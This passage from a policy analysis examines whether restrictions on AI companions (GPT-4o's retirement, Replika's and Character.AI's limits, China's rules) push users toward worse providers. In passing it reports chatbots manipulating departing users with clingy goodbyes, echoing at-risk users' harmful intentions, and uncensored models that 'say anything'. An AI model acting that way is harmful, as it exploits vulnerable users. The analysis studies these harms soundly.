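Two studies of the protest found little talk of moving elsewhere. Lai found relatively few accounts of migration in the August posts. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, which includes the final retirement, and used an AI model to sort them by main subject. Only 2.3% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives, which included the API as well as rival companies.

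Lai attributes this to many people seeing their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o. One user wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Someone who believes this would see no point in moving to Claude. Similarly, Wu found that 28% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model said nothing else was an equal replacement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) also suggests, based on attachment research, that the protest can be better explained as grief than as a sober comparison of what the models could do.

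This is some evidence for a low diversion ratio, but the sample is biased towards that result. People post under #keep4o because they want OpenAI to keep GPT-4o, so someone who has switched to Claude and is happy with it has less reason to keep posting. People who believe that GPT-4o has no equal replacement may also still try an inferior one, especially once the campaign has failed.

The protesters were also a small share of GPT-4o's users. Wu counted 6,270 accounts over eight months, about 6% of the lowest estimate of the model's daily users and under 1% of the highest. The rest may have accepted GPT-5.2, quietly switched to another provider, or stopped using chatbots.

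### Few departures, or a softened product?

The number of people who left ChatGPT for other providers was probably small. Hardly anyone still used GPT-4o at the end, few protesters wrote about leaving, and the market figures show no mass departure. But that doesn't establish that little harm moved with them. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, told the *Journal* that most of the 300 cases of delusion it had collected involved GPT-4o. The cases aren't a random sample, but if harm was that concentrated among the model's devoted users, even a few thousand departures could matter.

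The other interpretation is that restraint led OpenAI itself to partly retreat. The evidence from 2025 is stronger for this one. The company restored GPT-4o within days, and two months later Turley linked the safer model's weak appeal to competitive pressure and set a growth target. The target was fifty times the share of users who still chose GPT-4o in January (0.1%), so management was worried about ordinary users as well as those devoted to GPT-4o.

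But Gemini grew after Google released a popular image generator and a stronger model, and nobody has shown that its new users wanted more praise. A rival can therefore weaken a company's restraint without being more flattering itself. If the company becomes worried about growth, it may make its chatbot warmer because warmth has raised use before.

OpenAI's retreat also didn't continue through 2026. It retired GPT-4o and shelved adult mode while competition remained intense. By then it faced 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harm, which a California judge had consolidated. A lawyer for some of the plaintiffs says the suits forced OpenAI to retire GPT-4o. In August 2026 the company launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that is not allowed to suggest it has feelings for the user. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) asks why adults don't get the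 same protection. A likely answer is that more adults would object, as users did loudly in 2025.

The softening could have done more or less harm than losing users, depending on who would have left. The earlier example, in which four of 100 users leave for a rival twice as harmful, can help compare OpenAI's options. Suppose OpenAI could have kept everyone with half as much restraint, cutting harm by 30% instead of 60%, or could have kept the four by letting only them use the old model.

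| Company's choice | Total harm if everyone suffers equally | Total harm if five heavy users carry half |
|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 100 | 100 |
| Full restraint, four leave | 46.4 | 104 |
| Half the restraint for everyone, nobody leaves | 70 | 70 |
| Full restraint, but the four keep the old model | 42.4 | 64 |

Softening the product for everyone is worthwhile if the four are heavy users, but not if they are typical. Keeping the old model available for the few who insist on it works better in either case. OpenAI's August 2025 compromise resembled this second option, so the reversal looks less like a defeat for restraint than it did at the time.

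However, the table assumes that all four would otherwise go to the worse rival. If two of them would stop instead, and stopping did them no harm, withdrawing the old model would be as good as keeping it. If more than two would stop or accept the new model, withdrawing it would be better. So retiring GPT-4o in February 2026 probably reduced harm, unless most of its remaining use went to considerably worse providers. Claude, which people recommended most often as a replacement, wasn't obviously one of them.

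OpenAI could narrow the uncertainty by publishing its records of how many of GPT-4o's last daily users were still talking to ChatGPT a month later, for how long, and how many had cancelled their subscriptions, but it has not done so.

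## Where users of companion apps went after restrictions

Most people use ChatGPT for something other than companionship, so they have a reason to stay when it becomes less warm. Users of companion apps have less reason to stay when their companion changes. Replika removed erotic chat for all users in 2023, and Character.AI removed open-ended chat for minors in 2025.

### Replika without OpenAI

In 2020, Replika ran on OpenAI's language model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that sexual exchanges were common, and that when Replika began charging for them, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes replied with disturbing, detailed guidance. Other OpenAI employees argued that adults should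 be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content.

Replika carried on with other models and was still selling erotic role-play to subscribers in early 2023. OpenAI's restraint had changed Replika's supplier but not the app people used. A model supplier can do little about a use it dislikes if its customers can find another model that is good enough. Nobody seems to have tested whether Replika's later models answered Krueger's questions any better.

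### The end of erotic chat

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on the app. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide. Chatbots that used to flirt now replied "let's change the subject". The order applied only to Replika, so rival apps could continue as before.

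In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) studied how attached users were to Replika and how they reacted to the update. In a survey of 101 users, people felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not as close as to a family member. Another 120 users rated how much they would mourn different losses on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Both groups came from online Replika communities, where the most devoted users gather.

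De Freitas and colleagues used software to classify the emotions in 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from 23 a day before the change to 141 a day after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The negative share of posts rose by 11 percentage points, but it had barely changed around the same date in 2022. The forum's moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. The study can't show from posts alone how many people became ill or how long their distress lasted.

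About seven weeks after the change, Replika let users who had joined before 1 February, but not newer users, switch back to their old companion. This resembles OpenAI's compromise over GPT-4o, and it spares existing users further grief while preventing new attachments of the same kind. However, it may have given erotic chat back to minors who had joined with a false age, unless the new checks caught them.

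There is little evidence on how many users left for another app. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about romance with AI, drew on forums with names such as Replika_uncensored, SoulmateAI and CharacterAIrunaways, where some users asked for alternatives. The forum names and these requests don't show how many users moved. The posts that De Freitas and colleagues counted, like those under #keep4o, probably leave out most people who had happily switched.

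Users who switch apps can also lose the replacement. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), which classifies the ways people lose AI companions, lists the complete shutdown of the companion app Soulmate. Anyone who had moved there from Replika would have lost a second companion.

### Character.AI closes open-ended chat to minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day. It said it would lower the limit over the following weeks and end these chats by 25 November. Minors could still use characters to make videos, stories and streams. Fortune (2025) reports that Character.AI cited inquiries from regulators, and the company was also facing lawsuits from the families of teenagers who had died by suicide.

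The two-hour limit would have affected only heavier users. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) cites a company figure of 75 minutes a day for the average user. The full ban affected every minor the company could identify.

Karandeep Anand, then Character.AI's chief executive, said that fewer than 10% of its about 20 million monthly users, or at most two million people, had reported being under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. But Blake and colleagues found that half of the most engaged users in the company's official community on Discord, a group-chat service, were aged 13 to 17. Minors may therefore have made up a much larger share of heavy use than of all users.

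### How the age checks work

Since children can lie about their birthdays, Character.AI built a model to estimate users' ages. *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats* reports that the model relies partly on the kinds of characters a person chooses. An account that talks mostly to characters popular with 14-year-olds would look like a child's even if its owner claimed to be 30. Harrison Dupré reports in *Character.AI Users in Full Meltdown After Minors Banned From Chats* that the company also uses information from linked accounts, such as email. Character.AI also said it would use Persona, an outside company that asks people to upload government ID.

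The easiest way around these checks is to claim to be an adult and hope the model doesn't detect the lie. In research by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, a third of children had claimed to be 18 or over on social media. A teenager who knew how the model worked could also avoid the characters that mark users as teenagers, or start again with a new email address.

Character.AI hasn't published how often its model is wrong. If it missed 12% of minors, as OpenAI's did, then for every 100 minors it found, about 14 more would go undetected and still have open-ended chat.

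The age checks also drove away some adults. One 20-year-old told other users that they would never give ID to a chatbot site and would leave, since the app was "replaceable". An age limit can therefore displace people it was not meant to exclude, and they may prefer a rival because it doesn't check ages.

### Developers who recruited the leavers

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) is the best evidence of where some of these users went. After the ban, teenagers posted many pleas for alternatives on Reddit, and small developers answered them. The Bureau reviewed dozens of platforms and spoke to four developers.

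Dennis Colley launched HereHaven from Canada in January 2026. "People are leaving Character.AI. I'm totally trying to capitalise on it," he said. He said his core users were aged "16 to 25, give or take", so by his own account some were minors.

Noé Campo built Seewa AI in three weeks in Paris and launched it in March. He promoted it on Discord and kept a list of more than 40 Reddit pages to promote it on. By the time he spoke to the Bureau, it had nearly 400 users, about 5,000 messages and roughly $100 a month in subscriptions. Seewa told users that their conversations were encrypted and private, but Campo could read all of them. Users had also uploaded photos, and the site had tagged about a third of them as "intimate".

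Campo's software emailed people who hadn't written for several days, with messages such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" Unlike the manipulative goodbyes on larger apps, which appear while the user is still there, these emails reach people who have already stopped, and could raise the diversion ratio by bringing some of them back.

Minh Luong's OpenCharacter was much bigger, with 100,000 users by the time of the investigation. Luong had already sold it by then. He said users arrived from Character.AI communities "almost immediately", and that he attracted the first 10,000 by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. Users could connect AI models stripped of their safety training that would "pretty much say anything". Luong had read many of the chats and found them disturbing. Most were romantic or sexual role-play, and he thought the users were fairly young,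 but the site didn't collect their ages.

The average OpenCharacter user spent about 30 minutes a day on the site, while the top 1% spent three to four hours. That top 1% therefore accounted for only about 6% to 8% of total time on the site. For a group that small to suffer half of the harm, as in the heavy-user example, an hour would have to be much more dangerous for them than for everyone else, which is possible but can't be established from the hours alone.

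Many of the platforms only asked users to tick a box to confirm their age. The Bureau found characters built around incest, bullying and self-harm, including one looking for a "perfect suicide partner". Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs the role-play app AICHIKI from Romania, reads flagged conversations himself and has raised the minimum age from 13 to 16. But he said stronger age checks would drive users away. His app may well be safer than Seewa, but it would lose users to Seewa if it checked ages properly.

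### The size of the alternatives

The small sites are tiny compared with Character.AI. Surfshark, a company that sells VPNs, has collected figures for some of the larger apps.

| Service | Reported users |
|---|---|
| Character.AI | About 20 million a month |
| Chai | 10 million |
| Zeta | 6 million |
| OpenCharacter | 100,000 |
| Seewa AI | Nearly 400 |

Even if every OpenCharacter user had been a minor who left Character.AI because of the ban, they would make up only about 5% of two million. The true share must be lower, because some of OpenCharacter's users were adults and some may have joined before the ban.

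If 5% of the hours went to such sites and the rest to something harmless, an hour there would have to be 20 times as harmful as an hour on Character.AI to cancel the benefit. But if the rest went to large apps as harmful as Character.AI, total harm would rise even if the sites were only slightly worse. So the result depends mainly on how many minors moved to the large alternatives, which the Bureau didn't investigate.

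Those alternatives were already large before the ban. JanitorAI, SpicyChat and CrushOn, three uncensored companion sites, entered a16z's ranking of the 50 most visited AI websites in early 2024. PolyBuzz entered a16z's ranking of mobile apps later, but still before the ban. The rapid growth in companion apps that Rauh and colleagues describe also began before the ban, so many of the new apps would probably have appeared whatever Character.AI did.

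The most widely quoted traffic figure can't measure the ban's effect either, because the data were collected well before it. The Bureau reports that British users make between 46 and 91 million visits a month to AI companion platforms. That figure comes from *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025), which studied 110 platforms between January and March 2025. It includes an estimate of companionship use of ChatGPT, Gemini and similar assistants. The paper also puts visits to romantic and sexual sites at 5.2 million a month, or 44% of the British market. If that market excludes the general assistants, dedicated companion sites had only about 12 million visits a month.

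Their worldwide figures give a better idea of what a teenager leaving Character.AI would find. Romantic and sexual sites had about 29 million visitors a month, compared with 13 million for sites that mix several kinds of companionship, as Character.AI does. But people came back to the mixed sites about 16 times a month and to the romantic and sexual ones only three times. A teenager who tried a romantic or sexual site might therefore spend less time there than on Character.AI. Among 16 of the most popular platforms in Britain that had published policies, 15 had weak age checks.

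Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) reports that English-language companion apps had 68 million monthly users worldwide just after the ban. If Character.AI accounted for 20 million of them and all of its two million self-declared minors had moved to the other apps, those apps' total would have risen by about 4%. An increase of that size could easily go unnoticed in such a fast-growing market.

### Bankruptcy and sale

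Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, less than a year after the ban. In early December, a company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app, bidding more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash portion was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's technology and other intellectual property. Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023.

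Character.AI's own account attributes its bankruptcy to causes other than the ban, though a critic of unilateral restraint could easily present it as the result of doing the right thing. *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blames high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators. The company also said its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). The lawsuits came before the ban and helped to cause it, so the ban and the bankruptcy partly share a cause.

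Users had many other reasons to leave in 2026. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes hundreds of complaints about adverts, usage limits, new filters and a replacement model that users found generic. Several Reddit forums were devoted to finding alternatives or resisting the changes. Age verification was one of the complaints, but most of the others stemmed from the company's attempts to cut costs or raise money.

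The ban probably reduced revenue somewhat, because some minors paid or saw adverts and some adults refused the age checks. If minors really were less than a tenth of users, losing them alone probably didn't make the company fail. They may have mattered more if they made up half of the most active users, but heavy users on a free plan also cost the company more in computing. Without revenue figures by age group, outsiders can't tell whether excluding minors cost the company money or saved it money overall.

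The sale could undo some of the restraint. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the buyer will maintain the app's safety standards and won't receive the accounts or data of users under 18. But the buyer will presumably receive the accounts of minors whom the age checks mistook for adults. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have counted 2.1 million minors' accounts among more than 21 million American accounts. If those are the ones the company detected, and it missed 12% of all minors' accounts, roughly 290,000 more could be transferred as adults' accounts. A court hearing on the sale is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

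### How many moved, and how many stopped

The Bureau's investigation shows that some minors moved from Character.AI to sites with weaker safeguards, but not what share did. The reporters looked for developers who were recruiting departing users, so they would not have found teenagers who stopped using companion apps altogether.

Some users did want to quit. Harrison Dupré quotes a minor who compared the app to a drug, had tried and failed to give it up, and said that "having it taken away is for the better." Another said they had spent 13 hours a day on it and knew it was bad for them, but felt it was keeping them alive. Both could be called heavy users, but the ban might have helped the first and endangered the second.

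Stopping is also common without a ban. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of these, 108 (25%) no longer used chatbots at all. The study didn't examine the age limit, and people who didn't answer the second survey may have differed from those who did. But because some active users stop anyway, a count of teenagers who stopped after November 2025 would need a comparison group. Dataconomy (2025) reports that use by minors had already fallen noticeably after Character.AI's earlier safeguards.

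*What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of parenting and teenage forums on Reddit, found that 62% of the teenagers' posts that named a platform mentioned Character.AI, while 2.6% mentioned Janitor AI. These figures don't settle where users went, because they count mentions instead of following people from one app to another, and a famous app attracts more discussion. Parents mentioned PolyBuzz in 11% of their posts, more often than teenagers did. They may have been more alarmed by it, since many had found explicit material in their children's chats.

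Researchers could answer this properly with records that follow the same devices over time, as they have for adult sites. They could compare the app and website use of 16- and 17-year-olds with that of 18- and 19-year-olds before and after 25 November 2025. If time on Character.AI fell only in the younger group, any extra time this group spent on PolyBuzz, ChatGPT or small websites would give the diversion ratio. Researchers would also need to ask the teenagers about sleep, mood and time with friends, because hours alone wouldn't show whether those who stopped were better off.

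Character.AI could supply some of this data. It should know how many accounts it restricted, how many of their owners still make videos or stories there, and how many new "adult" accounts appeared on the same devices. Anonymous totals would be enough, and the company could publish them before the sale closes, which it expects around 31 December.

### Were minors safer on Character.AI?

The most serious objection to the ban is that teenagers who were going to use a companion anyway were safest on a large, closely watched platform. Character.AI had content filters, reports for parents and screen-time reminders, and families and states could sue it. Teenagers on Seewa relied on one developer, who read their chats despite having promised not to.

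A total ban also removes chats that do some good. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, some users supported stronger protection for minors but objected to removing emotional and creative support along with sexual content. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, opposes blanket legal bans and prefers parental controls and safeguards against specific, documented harms.

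However, the alleged harms occurred on Character.AI itself. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a romantic and sexual relationship with one of its characters. In early 2026, the company settled several lawsuits, including his mother's. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges in a complaint that the company designed characters to entice children and put engagement before their wellbeing. Settlements and complaints don't prove that the chatbots caused the harm, but supervision hadn't prevented these conversations.

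Tests with invented users also suggest that the large platform wasn't very safe. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) collected 1,586 exchanges between Character.AI and nine personas in 25 scenarios, and rated 35.7% of the replies harmful. Usually, the character had supported or echoed a user who was in danger. When it did this with a persona that had said it intended to do something risky, 60.3% of replies were harmful. Nobody has run the same test on Seewa or OpenCharacter, so these results can't show how much worse they are.

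Both sides could be right, since Character.AI may have harmed many teenagers and still been safer than the sites that recruited them. In that case the ban helped teenagers who stopped using companion apps and hurt those who moved to those sites. A much safer version for teenagers might have done better than either the old product or the ban by keeping some of them off those sites. But Character.AI had already tried filters and limits on romantic chat, and its record gives little reason to think that more of these would have been enough.

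## Laws, industry agreements and gatekeepers that bind many providers

Teenagers who lost Character.AI could move to HereHaven or Seewa because those sites had not adopted the same limit. A market-wide restriction would remove that option if every provider obeyed it. But users can leave a restricted chatbot for a large rival, a small site that regulators overlook, a foreign site, or an open-weight model on their own computer. Most laws deal with large rivals and do much less about the other three.

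### China's rules on humanlike AI

The largest test so far is in China, where the Interim Measures on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that offer the Chinese public continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of talking, according to the law firm シティユーワ法律事務所's Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

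Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner, a virtual relative or any similar close relationship. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for other humanlike services. Companies must also identify minors and switch them to a special mode that lets parents receive warnings, block particular characters and limit spending.

Adults may still have an AI partner. But a company may not pander to users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions. It may not encourage self-harm or produce pornography. The text also bans a long list of political content. After every two hours of continuous use, the service must remind users how long they have been using it. When a user asks to leave, it must stop rather than continue the conversation to keep them there. That rules out the manipulative replies to goodbyes that De Freitas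 and colleagues found on five companion apps.

Customer service, factual questions, work assistants, education and scientific research are exempt, but only if they involve no continuing emotional interaction. An assistant that comforts the same person every night could therefore lose its exemption. When the rules were still a draft, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that their effect would depend on whether they covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final text leaves this partly unresolved. In a Chinese legal critique, *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) still call for clearer definitions.

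Every provider must submit a safety assessment before launch, and again on reaching one million registered or 100,000 monthly users. The highest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), roughly what ByteDance's companion app Maoxiang earns from iPhone users in a day. The app has earned more than $22 million from them since March 2024, according to *字节最没存在感APP，年轻人抢着充钱* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅). The regulators' power to suspend or close a service is a much greater threat to companies.

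### What the big assistants closed

Tencent removed companions from its assistant Yuanbao on 30 June, two weeks before the rules took effect, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). In early July, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced that they would close their "agents", custom chatbots with their own personalities and voices. According to 鲍's *豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能* (2026), Qwen ended humanlike and user-made agents on 10 July and the rest on 15 July, and Doubao closed all its agents on 15 July but let users view and save old conversations until 15 October.

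The companies went further than the law required, since it exempts tutoring agents and still allows adults to have companions. 虎嗅's *你的AI对象，要被强制“下线”了* (2026), which republishes a report from the *Economic Observer*, explains that users could train even a practical agent to behave like a partner, and that with millions of agents to supervise, closing them all was the cheapest way to avoid trouble. A lawyer interviewed for the report thought it safest to move companions to a separate app, because one set of controls could hardly meet the standards for both an assistant and a companion.

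Money also played a part, because Doubao gave the agents away free and paid for all the computing they used. An ordinary question to an assistant takes three to five turns, while a companion chat can run to a hundred and needs a long memory, according to the TMTPost article *千万人与豆包AI伴侣共度的最后一周，哪些小厂在“商战”中喝汤？*.

### Maoxiang and the rival apps

ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, where they could recreate a character, but without its memory of past conversations. Some users suspected that ByteDance had closed the agents to push them to an app that charges, and they left many one-star reviews for Maoxiang. TMTPost's reporters could not trace the rumour to a source.

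The move changed ByteDance's incentives, whatever the company intended. It earned nothing from a long conversation with a Doubao agent. On Maoxiang it earns from adverts, memberships and a currency called "cat food", which users spend on things like a character's diary. Huxiu (虎嗅) interviewed a woman who had spent about 400 yuan on stories based on her chats, at less than one yuan a chapter. The law now forbids ByteDance to encourage dependence, but the company profits more from dependent users than it did before the move.

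Rivals tried to attract the same users. Xingye, a companion app from the AI company MiniMax, was among those offering "one-click moving" tools and promising users that they would never lose contact. MiniMax may be a worse provider in at least one respect. Shanghai's internet regulator had just singled out some of its agents, including one for "one-click undressing", in a campaign that removed more than 14,000 agents across the city. But the law also applies to MiniMax, and Sixth Tone reports that several chatbots started to require ID when Doubao's and Qwen's users arrived. Seewa and OpenCharacter had no such duty when teenagers came to them from Character.AI.

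People who rebuilt a character on another app were often disappointed. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a woman who had exchanged 35,000 messages with an agent based on her former boyfriend. She moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for another copy on a different platform, but neither felt the same. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) reports that others uploaded their chat histories to new apps. These accounts show that users tried to switch, but don't show how much time people spent with the copies afterwards.

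### Usage since July

The available figures show little sign of a mass move to Maoxiang. Its monthly users peaked at over three million and have mostly stayed between one and two million. They fell during 2025 and have been fairly stable over the past year, according to data 虎嗅 published in October. Doubao had 529 million monthly users in July. If 1% of them had moved to Maoxiang, it would have gained more than five million users.

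This suggests that most people who used Doubao's agents did not take up ByteDance's offer. They may have gone to Xingye, kept talking to Doubao's ordinary assistant, or stopped looking for companionship from AI. Only the last of these would show that the law reduced use. Also, many of the agents were never companions. For example, more than 20 million people had talked to an English tutor called Owen.

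The figures for the big assistants are even less informative. 杜 and 罗 (2026), in *AI App月报*, report that Doubao's monthly users rose by 0.17% in July while Qwen's main Chinese app lost 14.55% of its users. But 13 of the 20 largest AI apps lost users that month, and DeepSeek, which is not known for companions, lost 15.9%. 杜, 罗 and 任 (2026), in *AI应用月报*, found that Yuanbao and an image generator both lost users for a second month in August. Monthly user counts also include people who no longer have an AI boyfriend on Doubao but still open it for homework help.

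Companies still sell AI companions to adults. 虎嗅's *七夕怪谈* (2026) describes companies promoting them in August, before the Chinese equivalent of Valentine's Day. One new app, EVE, charged up to 328 yuan a month and let users unlock parts of the story by raising a character's affection. Angela Zhang, a law professor, told the Associated Press she doubted the rules would restrain the industry much.

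As with Character.AI's ban, researchers could learn far more from records from individual phones, by comparing people who had used Doubao's agents with similar people who had used only its ordinary assistant.

### Foreign services and Chinese exports

The Chinese rules probably don't apply to foreign chatbots. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reaches this conclusion because the rules don't mention foreign providers, while China's earlier regulation on generative AI expressly covers them. The country's internet controls still limit the use of foreign chatbots, since reaching ChatGPT or Gemini from China takes special network tools. But one of the Maoxiang users interviewed in October had already moved to Gemini because she thought it wrote better.

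Providers can leave too. The *Economic Observer* found that Chinese developers were turning to foreign markets, and that Europe and the United States accounted for about 60% of sales. Some release the same product under many names, which makes any one app easy to replace. Most of these apps contain material that China doesn't allow.

A national law can therefore reduce harm at home while pushing the country's worst providers towards users abroad. The new rules explain only part of the move, because many of these companies had already gone overseas for higher prices, and high computing costs gave them another reason. But a full count of the law's effects would have to include those on users abroad, such as American teenagers who download these apps.

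### The American states and Congress

California's SB 243, in effect since 1 January 2026, covers anyone who offers Californians a chatbot that can meet social needs and keep up a relationship over repeated conversations. That definition can include a general assistant, but the law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must publish a procedure for handling suicidal thoughts and make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might be misled. They must also remind minors at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to keep sexual images from them.

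The law's duties towards minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. A site that never asks users their age may therefore owe teenagers less than one that checks. OpenCharacter, for example, didn't ask. The law has no exemption for small operators, and it lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The first annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention are not due until July 2027, so evidence of compliance will take time.

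New York's law on AI companions, in force since 5 November 2025, protects users of all ages. Operators must respond to signs of suicidal thoughts by referring people to crisis services. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Neither state forbids flattery or bans companions for adults, so a rival provider can comply with both laws and still offer a clingy companion.

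The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, goes much further. As Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, it would require chatbot companies to verify every user's age and bar minors from AI companions, with the US attorney general as the main enforcer. A national rule like this would have applied to Character.AI and its American rivals at the same time. But federal enforcers would have the same trouble as the states in reaching a developer in Paris or Romania.

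### Britain, the European Union and Australia

Britain's Online Safety Act predates most companion apps and fits them badly. It covers services where users share content with one another, search services, and providers of pornography. The Act covers Character.AI because its users share characters, but a private one-to-one companion that neither searches the web nor produces pornography can fall outside it. In February 2026 the government promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content.

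Small services covered by the Act must still protect children, but its most extensive duties apply only to the largest platforms. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In January 2026 it began investigating the age checks on an AI companion service run by Novi. Foreign companies can be hard to punish. 4chan, an American message board, refused to pay a £20,000 fine from Ofcom and challenged the regulator in an American court.

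The EU's AI Act prohibits AI that manipulates people, or exploits vulnerabilities such as their age, in ways that cause significant harm. It applies to any company that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. National authorities enforce it, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover. Since August 2026, companies must also tell people when they are talking to an AI. But it will be difficult to prove that a warm chatbot manipulated someone and caused significant harm, and the Act doesn't cover people who run a model at home for private use. Privacy law has had a more visible effect so far. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million, partly for failing to check users' ages.

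Australia's industry codes have covered AI companions since March 2026. Services that can produce sexual material or content encouraging self-harm must check users' ages before giving them access to it. The codes apply to foreign companies with Australian users, and eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. In October 2025, it ordered four companion providers, including Character.AI and Chai, to explain how they protect children. Most Australian children kept using restricted social media platforms, which is a reason to wait for evidence from users before assuming that the codes work.

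| Rules | Large rivals | Small sites | Foreign sites | Self-run models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Covered | Covered, and app stores must check them | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| California and New York | Covered | Covered | Covered if they serve residents, but hard to reach | Not covered |
| Britain | Some companions covered | Same gaps, with fewer duties | Covered if they target or have many British users | Not covered |
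| European Union | Covered | Covered | Covered if they serve the EU market | Private use exempt |
| Australia | Covered | Covered | Covered if they serve Australians | Private use not covered |

### App stores, payment firms and model suppliers

A regulator that can't find a developer may still act through a company the developer depends on. China's rules require app stores to check whether a companion app has completed its safety assessment, and to refuse or remove it if it hasn't. One app store can apply this check to thousands of developers, including foreign ones.

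App stores can't do much about websites, however, and many small companion services run in a browser. A company can also release another app after one leaves the stores. In 2023 MiniMax withdrew its companion app Glow from several stores because of pornographic content. Its later app Xingye was among those recruiting Doubao's users this summer.

Payment firms can put pressure on websites as well. Pornhub deleted most of its videos only after Visa and Mastercard stopped processing its payments, and a card network can cut off a site in any country. But this works best on sites that depend on subscriptions. Seewa was taking in about $100 a month, so its developer had little income to lose. Payment firms also answer to their own shareholders and may cut off lawful services to avoid controversy.

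A model supplier can cut off a companion app, as OpenAI did with Replika. 董 and 汪 recommend giving direct and indirect providers of humanlike services separate legal duties, which could clarify what the supplier and the app are each responsible for. Separate duties would help most with apps built on models that only one company can run.

Open-weight models limit what all three gatekeepers can control. Someone who has downloaded one needs no app store, no subscription and no further permission from its developer. A law could put duties on the sites that distribute models, as Australia already does for the most serious illegal material, but copies of the models would keep circulating.

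Running an AI companion at home takes some effort. TMTPost notes that users of SillyTavern, a free role-play program, have to build their setup from scratch and keep adjusting it. Doubao's agents, by contrast, worked on a phone within minutes. Open-weight models are therefore a bigger problem when a small site runs one on rented servers for people who won't set up their own. That site has a hosting company, a web address and usually a way to take payments, all of which a regulator can target.

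### What competitors may agree on

Companies could also agree among themselves to show restraint, but competition law limits such agreements. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic jointly decided how warm their chatbots could be, they would be agreeing not to compete on something that users value. Good intentions would be a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

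The safest agreements leave each company free to decide what it sells. Competitors can generally pool research on dependence, develop a shared test for sycophancy, or write a voluntary standard that anyone may adopt or exceed. They should not discuss prices, customer data or launch plans. A joint promise to cap daily use, or to boycott an app whose maker refuses to sign, would be much riskier.

European law leaves somewhat more room for such agreements. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing-machine makers to agree to stop producing their least efficient models, because the savings on electricity outweighed the loss of choice. Chatbot companies could try a similar argument for dropping manipulative goodbyes. They would need good evidence that users would benefit, and regulators would be suspicious of any cap that raised the companies' profits, as a cap can in Ichihashi and Kim's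 model.

IEEE 7014-2024, a published standard from a worldwide association of engineers, addresses part of the problem by setting out ethical practices for systems that imitate empathy. But it is voluntary, so a company like Nastia, which advertises "uncensored AI chat", can ignore it. In Australia, by contrast, industry associations write codes, and once eSafety registers a code, it binds even companies that did not want to join.

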